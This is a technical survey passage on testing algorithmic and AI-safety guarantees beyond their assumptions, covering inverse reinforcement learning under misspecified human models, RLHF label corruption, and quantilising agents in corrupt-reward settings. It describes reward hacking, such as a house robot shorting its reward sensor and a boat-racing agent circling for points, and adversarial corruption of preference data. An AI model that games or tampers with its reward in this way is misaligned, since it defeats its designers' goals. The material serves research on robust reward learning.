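Computer scientists who study algorithms with predictions ask how much an algorithm gains from a prediction that may be wrong. They usually measure the algorithm's competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the lowest cost possible with hindsight. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is perfect, and robustness is the worst ratio over all predictions. An algorithm is smooth if its performance declines gradually as the prediction error grows. In a test outside a proof's assumptions, consistency corresponds to the control in which the assumptions hold, robustness to a cap on the loss, and smoothness to how performance changes between the two.

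Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, use the example of a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, without knowing how long the season will last. Someone who simply trusts a forecast of the number of skiing days pays at most OPT + η, where η is the error in days, but η has no limit. A more cautious skier buys early if the forecast is long and late if it is short, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that sets how early and how late. The ratio is then at most

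$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{\lambda},\; \lambda + \frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OPT}}\right).$$

With λ = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 for a perfect forecast. Forecast error adds a term that grows linearly until the bound reaches its cap of 3, at an error of 75 percent of OPT.

Other algorithms are brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small error can raise the ratio to the robustness bound. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, analyse a search for a target on a line. With a common setting, the searcher walks exactly to the predicted position before turning round, and travels at most three times the distance to the target if the prediction is correct. If the target is slightly beyond that position, the searcher turns back too soon and the ratio jumps to almost 9, which is no better than searching without a prediction.

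Their formula also implies that a small underestimate can be worse than a large one. For a distant target, an underestimate of 1 percent gives a ratio of 8.9, but an underestimate of 50 percent gives only 5. In both cases the searcher walks about eight times the predicted distance before the trip that reaches the target, so a smaller prediction means less walking. Testing only large errors would therefore miss the worst case. Benomar and Perchet remove the jump in the ratio by making the searcher overshoot the prediction by a random amount. With a moderate overshoot, the expected ratio is at most 4 for a perfect prediction and 4.24 for a 1 percent underestimate.

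An algorithm with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness may have to be brittle. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that it must be for one currency-trading problem, but *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) gives algorithms for a related problem that achieve the best combination and are also smooth. A recent scheduling algorithm by Li, Christianson and Li reverts to sharing the machine equally among all jobs as soon as one job's predicted length turns out to be wrong. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, object that predicted lengths are never perfect, so in practice the algorithm would always revert. Their own algorithm uses only the predicted order of the jobs, so errors in length that leave the order unchanged do not affect it. Heavy-tailed reward errors,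 in which extreme values are unusually common, raise a similar concern for methods that limit optimisation.

### How the measure creates or hides a cliff

Whether a decline looks graceful depends on what the experimenter measures. An experimenter can check whether the bound still holds, how much performance has dropped, and whether the system has started to behave differently. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the median of the eleven sensors stays within 0.2 degrees of its honest value if at most three readings are corrupt. With four, the bound fails, but the largest error rises by only 0.1 degrees and the heating works much as before. With six, an attacker controls the heating. A plot of whether the bound holds would drop at four, although the heating isn't seriously affected until six.

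All-or-nothing scores can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. For example, if a task has ten steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and the score counts only perfect runs, the success rate is p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Average steps correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |

The same system loses about a fifth of its correct steps and almost nine tenths of its completed tasks, and both columns are correct. If one bad step ruins the result, users experience the completion rate, but a large drop in that rate doesn't show that the system's behaviour changed suddenly.

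Averaging across environments can hide abrupt failures. If a method fails completely in one environment at one corrupt state, in a second at two, and so on up to ten environments, its average performance falls by a tenth of its original level with each added corrupt state, even though the failure in each environment is abrupt. It helps to plot each environment separately before averaging.

This problem arose in a well-known dispute over reports that some abilities were absent from smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that more than 92 percent of the claimed cases on a large benchmark appeared under two measures, an exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice score of one or zero. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens (short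 pieces of text) were wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement as the models got larger. Small test sets caused part of the effect, because a model that completes one task in a thousand will most likely score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

Later work found jumps that remained when the measure changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, and still found a tipping point when it compared performance with pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported that several continuous measures changed abruptly at once in a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues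 showed that a sharp curve under one all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a sudden change, but they did not rule such changes out. A jump in several continuous measures at once is much stronger evidence.

### Fixing the measure and threshold in advance

An experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often make the same data look graceful or abrupt. Before the first run, the experimenter should write down a continuous measure of the quantity that the theorem bounds, the level of loss that would matter in use, and how large an increase in loss between neighbouring violation sizes will count as abrupt. The experimenter should add a pass-or-fail score if users would also experience the outcome that way. If another measure later proves more informative, the experimenter can add it, but should label it as a later choice and still publish the original.

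For the heating controller, the experimenter could measure the largest shift in degrees and treat 0.3 degrees as the level that matters. They would corrupt from zero to six readings and call the decline abrupt wherever one more corrupted reading adds over 0.3 degrees to the shift. With the median, the shift reaches 0.3 degrees at four corrupted readings, but the decline is abrupt only at six. With the mean, both happen at one corrupted reading.

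## Building the violation: natural or worst-case

Once the measure and the threshold are fixed, the experimenter has to violate the assumption by a controlled amount. They can imitate the errors that are likely to occur in practice, or look for the error that does the most damage. Researchers who study how machines infer people's goals have tried both and got very different results.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

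In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program receives a record of what someone did and looks for the reward function that best explains it. This is useful when people can demonstrate a task but can't write down a reward for it. To reason from actions back to goals, the program needs a model of how people with given goals behave. A model in which people always take the best action is too strict, since a single slip would contradict it. Many methods therefore use the Boltzmann model of a noisily rational person, who takes better actions more often:

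$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, so later rewards count for less. β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If two routes to work are worth 3 and 2, someone with β = 1 takes the better one on 73 percent of days, and someone with β = 3 on 95 percent. An IRL program reverses this calculation. If it assumes β = 1 and the person takes one route on 73 percent of days, it infers that this route is worth 1 more than the other.

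*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states a guarantee for a person who fits the Boltzmann model exactly. With unlimited data, a program based on that model will infer a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward. The assumption to break in a test is that the person fits the model exactly, which no real person does.

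### A dial that starts at zero

The experimenter needs a single parameter, v, that sets the size of the violation. In IRL, v could be the amount by which the simulated person's discount factor falls below the one in the model, so the person becomes more short-sighted as v rises. Overconfidence would need a separate parameter because it distorts behaviour differently. The experimenter keeps the environment, the number of demonstrations and the program's settings the same throughout.

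In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) simulated people by starting with one who fits the model and gradually increasing a bias. They measured the size of the violation as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, which is zero when the two match and grows as the person's actions become less likely under the model. In one of their three gridworlds (small maps divided into squares), the same bias caused a larger error than in the other two. The KL divergence was also larger there, so it predicted the error better than the amount of bias did.

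Besides the in-assumption control at v = 0, it helps to run a method that has no guarantee, such as behavioural cloning, which copies the person's actions without inferring a goal. A short-sighted person gives poor demonstrations, which would hurt almost any method. If IRL and cloning get worse at the same rate, the cause is probably the demonstrations rather than the wrong model of the person. Hong and colleagues did not run this comparison. A tester can also separate the two causes by giving the same demonstrations to a program with the correct model, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) did in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

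The experimenter can then vary two violations together, since their effects can compound, as those of overconfidence and human error did in the off-switch game. Two violations can also hide each other. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, overconfident people headed for a distant goal and short-sighted people stopped at a nearer reward. Someone with both biases might look almost rational, although the model of them would be wrong in two ways.

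### Likely errors and the worst possible error

Natural violations are the better guide to everyday losses, and experimenters can base them on measurements. For example, a doctor's decision may look like a mistake because the doctor knew something that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) measures this missing information by finding the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. However, natural violations represent only the conditions the experimenter sampled, and new users or a stronger optimiser may bring different errors.

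A method that survives the worst-case violation of a given size survives every other violation of that size. But the worst case may never occur, and if every available method fails, a designer can't use the test to choose among them.

The two approaches can give opposite verdicts on the same method. Suppose a program has 100 records of someone choosing between two routes, 55 for A and 45 for B, and infers that the person prefers A. Ten of the records are then reversed. If the ten are picked at random, A keeps its majority about 91 percent of the time. If an adversary reverses ten of the records for A, B leads 55 to 45. Both cases have the same number of errors, so the claim that the method "tolerates 10 percent errors" means little unless the reader knows whether chance or an adversary chose them.

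### Small errors in the human model

Hong and colleagues proved a negative result for any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, any model of the person and any violation size above zero, there is a possible person within that distance of the model for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its maximum possible value. This holds even if every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

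The proof constructs the person from the recorded data. It starts with the model and raises the probability of actions in a tiny interval around each recorded action, but only for someone with one particular goal, far from the one the program will infer. The intervals are so small that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But every recorded action falls inside one of them, so the program infers the wrong goal from the data.

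In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The only recorded choice is 1, so the program infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but this person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, they would pick a number in it about 3 times in 10,000. The failure therefore requires both an unusual person and a very unrepresentative record, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

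Their positive result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence.

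With unlimited data, the program chooses the parameters that fit best, and the true parameters can fit worse than these by at most the KL divergence. Under log-concavity, parameters at distance d from the best ones fit worse by at least cd²/2. So if the true parameters are at distance d, cd²/2 can't exceed the KL divergence.

This bound on the squared error is linear in the violation, so the error can grow with the violation's square root. With c = 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 between the model and the person allows an error of 0.14, and a divergence of 0.0001 still allows 0.014. The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

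Hong and colleagues also bounded the KL divergence for a person who misjudges how the environment responds to actions. In their gridworlds, which have five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound is 75,000 times the size of the misjudgement. A misjudgement of 0.01 gives a bound of 750, which is too large to rule anything out, so their experiments are more informative than this bound.

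In the gridworlds, moves went in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time, and the program inferred the value of a distant goal from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated the risk of moving in the wrong direction or were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the program inferred the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations of a pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning to fly. In both settings, the reward error grew less than proportionally to the KL divergence, without a sudden jump.

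Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. When they mixed more of this policy into the program's model, the inferred reward steadily improved. But this mixing moves the model straight towards how people actually played, whereas in practice researchers may fix one error and introduce another. Each task also had only one unknown number, so few wrong reward functions could explain the same behaviour.

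### When different goals explain the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate allow many reward functions to fit the data equally well. They measure error by how differently two reward functions rank policies, on a scale where 0 means the same order, 1 the opposite order and about 0.5 no relation. They object to the plain distance between parameters that Hong and colleagues used, because doubling every reward changes that distance but not the ranking. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are also close together by that measure, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

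Their exact condition for the Boltzmann model is that the error stays within ε if and only if each real person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of that person's own. A wrong β meets this condition with zero error. If the commuter above has β = 3 and the program assumes 1, its estimate of the difference between the routes is three times the true value, but it still ranks them correctly.

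In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error if only the best policy matters. The model then works as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes people act optimally tolerates no error even by this weaker standard.

Most other errors do not meet the exact condition. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees an accurate ranking when the observed behaviour deviates slightly from the model. Someone with only a slight preference between actions chooses almost at random, so a small error can reverse the preference that the program infers.

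They also proved that a wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, can produce a ranking unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or take a two-step detour, and prefers the direct route by 1. The person's discount factor is 0.98, but the program assumes 0.99. The program could explain the preference with a reward of 1 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. It could equally infer an additional reward of 297 for the first step of the detour and −300 for the second, since these cancel at a discount factor of 0.99 (0.99 × 300 = 297). At the person's own factor of 0.98, the detour is worth 297 − 294 = 3, which is more than the direct route's 1, so a robot serving this person would wrongly take the detour.

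The degradation curve for this worst case jumps at zero only because rewards can be arbitrarily large. If the two discount factors differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the misleading rewards would have to be ten times larger to cause the same error. If the designer capped every reward at 10, a difference of 0.01 could shift the comparison by at most 0.1, and only preferences weaker than that could be reversed. The loss in this example would then grow in proportion to the violation. Skalse and Abate therefore suggest restricting the set of reward functions, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward function.

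A wrong model of the environment causes similar trouble. Suppose an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right, and moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Its average reward is 1 if every move earns 1, but also if moving right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. Someone who watches a person on the slippery grid can't tell which reward applies, but on a dry grid the first favours going right and the second penalises it.

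Some recent guarantees explicitly allow for such errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the environments in which to watch an expert, which helps to separate reward functions that look alike in any single environment. If the expert doesn't fit the model, for example because β is wrong, the bounds still hold with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. A wrong β matters here because the objective includes a bonus for randomness, so the scale of the rewards affects the policy.

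### Options the person never considered

Freedman and colleagues examined a robot that is wrong about which options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they overlook a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The experiments used random sets of options for a simulated person and a robot in four gridworlds, with 24 runs for each kind of error. Regret was measured against a robot that saw the same demonstration and knew the person's real options, so a negative value means the error helped.

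| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's and others | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers, and the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. One run, with a regret of 24.7, accounted for half of the last row's average, while the median regret was zero for every kind of error.

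The number of wrong options is therefore a poor measure of violation size. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so missed a route that avoided lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, which led to a loss of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, but the robot in this test had assumed too many.

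People can also fail to notice parts of their surroundings, and such natural violations are not always mild. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. IRL could not capture the driver's behaviour, even when the rewards, β, the discount factor and a rate of random choices were all adjustable.

### Human models behind language models

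Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a similar assumption. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score for each response under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how real preferences break this assumption when annotators disagree or when preferences form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

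A cycle in the preferences can reverse the conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, where b beats d 98 percent of the time, d beats c 94 percent of the time, and c beats b 64 percent of the time. One way of averaging the comparisons puts a and b ahead of c and d, but the fitted reward model gives c and d the higher average score. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a jump at zero for adversarial errors. Any departure from Bradley–Terry raises the number of random comparisons needed for n responses from roughly n log n to roughly n² as n grows, although this doesn't make RLHF useless.

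Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied disagreement between users who each fit the Bradley–Terry model. If each user supplies one comparison and β is 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average satisfaction. RLHF's worst case can be exponentially bad in β when the trained model must stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats in pairwise comparisons, essentially matches the best possible guarantee. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers the average user but not particular groups.

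Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0 to 50 percent of a dataset's comparisons and trained two sizes of reward model. Swapping 16 percent of the comparisons halved the average gap between the two responses' scores for the smaller model, and swapping 33 percent halved it for the larger. But swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy at picking the preferred response by less than one percentage point, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

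Wu then compared two violations of the same size. Swapping the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the 30 percent with the weakest preferences nearly destroyed it. The more harmful pattern may also be the more natural one, because when Wu told language models that they had chosen a response they had rejected, the models were more likely to accept this if their original preference was weak.

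Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, simulated annotators with systematic biases, such as giving too much weight to a first impression. Their remedy gives each comparison its own β, which is low if a language model judges that the preferred answer reflects a bias. Models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often. However, between half and five sixths of the labels in each experiment were biased, so the results don't show how much harm a few biased labels do.

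### Which result should guide a designer

The natural results are the better guide if nothing in the system selects the errors. People's quirks don't depend on which actions someone records, so Hong and colleagues' negative theorem is a weak reason to distrust honest demonstrations. The theorem matters much more if an adversary can supply the demonstrations or labels.

Optimisation can also find the bad case without an adversary, as it did for the boat-racing agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same risk for reward models that are accurate on average. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred reward rather than the performance of a policy trained on it, because some environments amplify small errors. Their reassuring curves therefore don't show what would happen if a strong optimiser were applied to the inferred reward.

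An experimenter can optimise the inferred reward and measure the true one. Wu did a version of this, using each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses and the model trained on clean labels to score the picks. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

The discount-factor result needs a different check. Nobody is searching for the misleading reward function, but the data can't rule it out, so the outcome depends on which of the explanations that fit equally well the program happens to select. A designer who can justify a cap on rewards, or who can observe people in several different environments, can reasonably rely on the natural curve. Other designers should plan for the worst case.

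## Learning from corrupted reward when corruption exceeds the limit

A reward signal can also be wrong because of a software bug, a faulty sensor or an agent that tampers with it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. They call a Markov decision process with such errors a corrupt reward Markov decision process. All its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

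Since no agent can do well if every pattern of corruption is possible, a guarantee has to restrict the corruption. The main one in the paper uses three assumptions:

- At most q states have corrupt rewards.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in a state for as long as it likes.
- Good states are plentiful. As Everitt and colleagues put it in the conference version, at least half the states have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a third have 2/3 or more, and so on for every other level.

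The first assumption limits how many rewards can be wrong, but not how large each error can be. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of each error instead, but rejected this because the boat-racing agent and the robot in the shower both received high rewards for states worth little or nothing.

These assumptions don't protect an agent that maximises observed reward. With two corrupt states among 100, it can earn 0.01 per step when 1 was available. A Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. Once it has seen every observed reward, it settles on one state, and in some world that satisfies the assumptions, that state is corrupt.

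### Choosing at random among good-looking states

The quantilising agent, based on an idea that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids having a favourite. It wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Its guarantee takes four steps to derive:

1. Call the number of states that pass the threshold n. Each honest one has a true reward of at least δ.
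2. At most q of the n are corrupt, and these may be worth nothing. The expected true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − q/n).
3. Because good states are plentiful, n is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. The expected true reward is then at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
4. A higher δ makes each honest state better but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|).

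Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With 10,000 states and a limit of 100 corrupt ones, the threshold is 0.9, at least 1,000 states pass it, and the expected true reward is at least 0.81.

Other kinds of randomness don't give this protection. Many agents occasionally take a random action, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, most random actions will too. The quantilising agent is safer because it chooses randomly among states, regardless of how many routes lead to each.

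The guarantee is much weaker when the agent can't stay in a state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues give a version for agents that have to keep moving, in which the agent chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. The bound has the same form as in step 2, but δ can't exceed the average observed reward that such policies collect. If an agent can at best collect a reward of 1 every tenth step and nothing in between, δ is at most 0.1 and the guaranteed true reward is even lower. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use, partly because the agent would have to evaluate every policy.

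### More corrupt states than the limit

The table shows what happens as the number of corrupt states grows past the limit while the threshold stays at 0.9. It compares the proof's lower bound with the worst possible outcome in a world where 1,000 states are worth 0.9 each and the other 9,000 are worth nothing. A simple world is enough because the proof uses the third assumption only at the chosen threshold.

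| Corrupt states | Bound from the proof | Worst case if errors only raise rewards | Worst case for any errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the limit) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Performance declines gradually past the limit of 100 corrupt states, because each worthless state that looks good slightly lowers the agent's chance of picking a good one. A sudden collapse becomes possible at 1,001 corrupt states, about ten times the limit. An adversary can then make all 1,000 good states look bad and one bad state look good, so the agent can only choose the bad one. If errors can only raise rewards, as in the shower example, the good states always stay in the pool and this collapse can't happen.

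In general, the breakdown point is just above √(q|S|) corrupt states, so designers can change it by changing the limit. A limit of 400 lowers the threshold to 0.8 and doubles the breakdown point to about 2,000. But the agent is then guaranteed a reward of only 0.8 per step, instead of 0.9, when there is no corruption.

### The gridworld as an out-of-assumption test

Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilising agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles are worth 0.1. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. For each setting, they ran the agent 100 times for a million steps. They presented the results as illustrating the theory, but the experiment also breaks one of the theory's assumptions.

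With q = 1 and 25 states, the recommended threshold is 0.8 and the guaranteed true reward is 0.64. The third assumption requires at least five tiles with a true reward of 0.8 or more, but the grid has only one, two or four. At this threshold, the measured true reward was 0.765 with four goal tiles, 0.504 with two and 0.049 with one. In these results, performance degrades abruptly as good states become rare.

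However, they don't all fit the agent's own definition. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile have an observed reward above 0.1, so the pool is the same at all three thresholds that Everitt and colleagues tried. With k goal tiles, the agent should land on one of them with probability k/(k + 1), for an expected true reward of 0.9k/(k + 1). Everitt and colleagues don't make this comparison, but readers can make it from the published averages.

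| Goal tiles | Predicted by the definition | Measured, δ = 0.2 | Measured, δ = 0.5 | Measured, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Over 100 runs, chance would typically move each average by about 0.04. The results for two and four goal tiles are compatible with the prediction, although 0.504 is somewhat low. With one goal tile, 0.378 could be due to chance, but 0.133 and 0.049 fall below 0.45 by seven and nine times the typical deviation.

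The broken assumption can't explain these two results, because the bound in step 2 of the proof doesn't require good states to be plentiful. With two tiles in the pool and a threshold of 0.8, the agent should earn at least 0.8 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.40, but it earned 0.049. The grid satisfies every assumption behind that step, so the experiment failed a control it should have passed. The most likely explanation is that the program differed from the definition, at least in the runs with one goal tile.

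The observed rewards support the same conclusion. True and observed rewards differ only on the corrupt tile, by exactly 1, so the difference between their averages is the share of time the agent spent there. With one goal tile, this share should be 50 percent, but it was 46, 81 and 93 percent at the three thresholds. At δ = 0.2, the average observed reward was 0.838. An agent that stays on either tile in the pool would observe at least 0.9, so this agent must have spent roughly an eighth of its time elsewhere. With two and four goal tiles, the averages are what one would expect if the agent had stayed on a single high-reward tile in every run.

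The experiment ran in Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a public JavaScript framework for reinforcement learning agents. The repository's front page doesn't explain the result, and its list of agents doesn't include the quantilising one. The program may have kept exploring after it had chosen a tile, applied the threshold to something other than the observed reward, or used different settings for the runs with one goal tile. Agents in the framework choose every action in a single function, so anyone repeating the experiment could use it to record which tiles were in the pool and which one the agent picked.

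Until someone does so, 0.049 is poor evidence that quantilising fails abruptly when good states are rare. The definition predicts a decline from 0.72 with four goal tiles to 0.60 with two and 0.45 with one, and then a drop to zero with none. The four-tile result is also nearly a control that meets the proof's assumptions. The four goal tiles and the corrupt tile make five that pass the threshold, as the proof requires, and the measured 0.765 is above the guaranteed 0.64.

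Even the weakest quantilising result was better than that of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward. Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and earned between 0.009 and 0.031.

### Cross-checking and its threshold

The quantilising agent learns a state's reward only by going there, so it can't check a suspicious reading. Other sources of information would allow this. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues model this by letting the agent receive reports in each state about the rewards of other states. If a state is corrupt, all the reports received there may be false.

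"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the entire true reward function if each state's reward is reported from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are false and the true ones all agree, so the majority is right. If q is 2, five reports are enough, but with four, two false reports could tie with two true ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's reward is reported only from that state, so a single corrupt state is enough to break the condition.

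Everitt and colleagues expect that learning from stories, or from careful human evaluations made in a safe place, could meet the condition. Learning by watching a person act may not, because actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. For a grid of 25 tiles and five actions, the proof gives an upper bound of about 76 quadrillion steps on the expected learning time, though a sensible agent would need far fewer.

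Like the median, and unlike quantilising, cross-checking can fail as soon as corruption exceeds the limit. With five observers, the accepted reward is exactly right when two are corrupt. If a third is also corrupt, all three can give the same false report, which then becomes the accepted reward.

Random corruption is much less harmful. Take a world of 100 states in which five randomly chosen states report on each. If ten states are corrupt, five times the limit, and always report the same false reward, the majority report on a given state is false only 0.7 percent of the time. But the chance that this happens to at least one of the 100 states is about 49 percent. If the false reward is the highest available, an agent that maximises reward will go to that state, so the share of wrong rewards is a poor guide to the loss. Picking at random among the states with high cross-checked rewards would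 be safer. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether combining random choice with cross-checking has a stronger guarantee when the cross-checking condition nearly holds.

### Corrupt rewards that stand out

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) replaces the limit on the number of corrupt states with the assumption that true rewards change gradually between nearby states, while corrupt rewards stick out as spikes. Under this assumption, an algorithm can identify the corrupt states, and the agent can learn from the others.

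One of their experiments, in a gridworld called OnTheWay, breaks a condition of one of their propositions in a way that they expected the method to still work. The agent reached the optimal reward but needed about twice as much data. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single, mild violation and doesn't show how severe a violation can be before the method fails.

The number of corrupt states would be a poor measure of how badly the assumption is violated in such a test. In a row of tiles worth 0.1 each, where true rewards are assumed never to differ by more than 0.3 between neighbours, a corrupt tile that shows 1.0 is easy to spot, and so are five such tiles spaced apart. But if five neighbouring tiles show 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the corruption looks like genuine reward because no step exceeds 0.3. The assumption can also fail without corruption. In the gridworld of Everitt and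 colleagues, a genuine goal tile worth 0.9 among tiles worth 0.1 looks corrupt too.

Other methods for learning from faulty rewards rely on different assumptions. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* lists three common ones: the designers know the pattern of errors in advance, the agent can get some clean rewards, or the errors don't change which policy is best. The boat race breaks the last assumption because the faulty reward scores circling in the lagoon higher than winning. The framework is meant to handle unknown errors without these assumptions.

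### Corruption budgets

In bandit problems with corrupted rewards, researchers usually let an adversary change the reward in any round but cap the sum of all the changes at a corruption budget. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies linear bandits with d features per action. Its algorithm estimates the feature weights by regression and gives less influence to rewards for unfamiliar actions, where one false reward could distort the estimate most.

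The user supplies a budget B. If the actual corruption stays within it, regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

$$d\sqrt{T} + dB,$$

ignoring logarithms. A budget of √T adds a term no larger than the one already there, so this much protection is almost free. If the corruption exceeds B, the theorem no longer rules out regret proportional to T, which means that the learner may keep losing at the same rate for the whole run.

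Any learner that does well on clean data must have a cliff of this kind, as an example with two actions shows. Over 10,000 rounds, action A gives an average reward of 0.5 and action B gives 0.4. A good learner tries B 1,000 times before giving up on it, for a regret of 100. Now suppose B's true average is 0.6, but an adversary subtracts 0.2 each time the learner tries it. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it still chooses A in 9,000 rounds. Its regret is now 900, although the adversary has subtracted only 200 in total.

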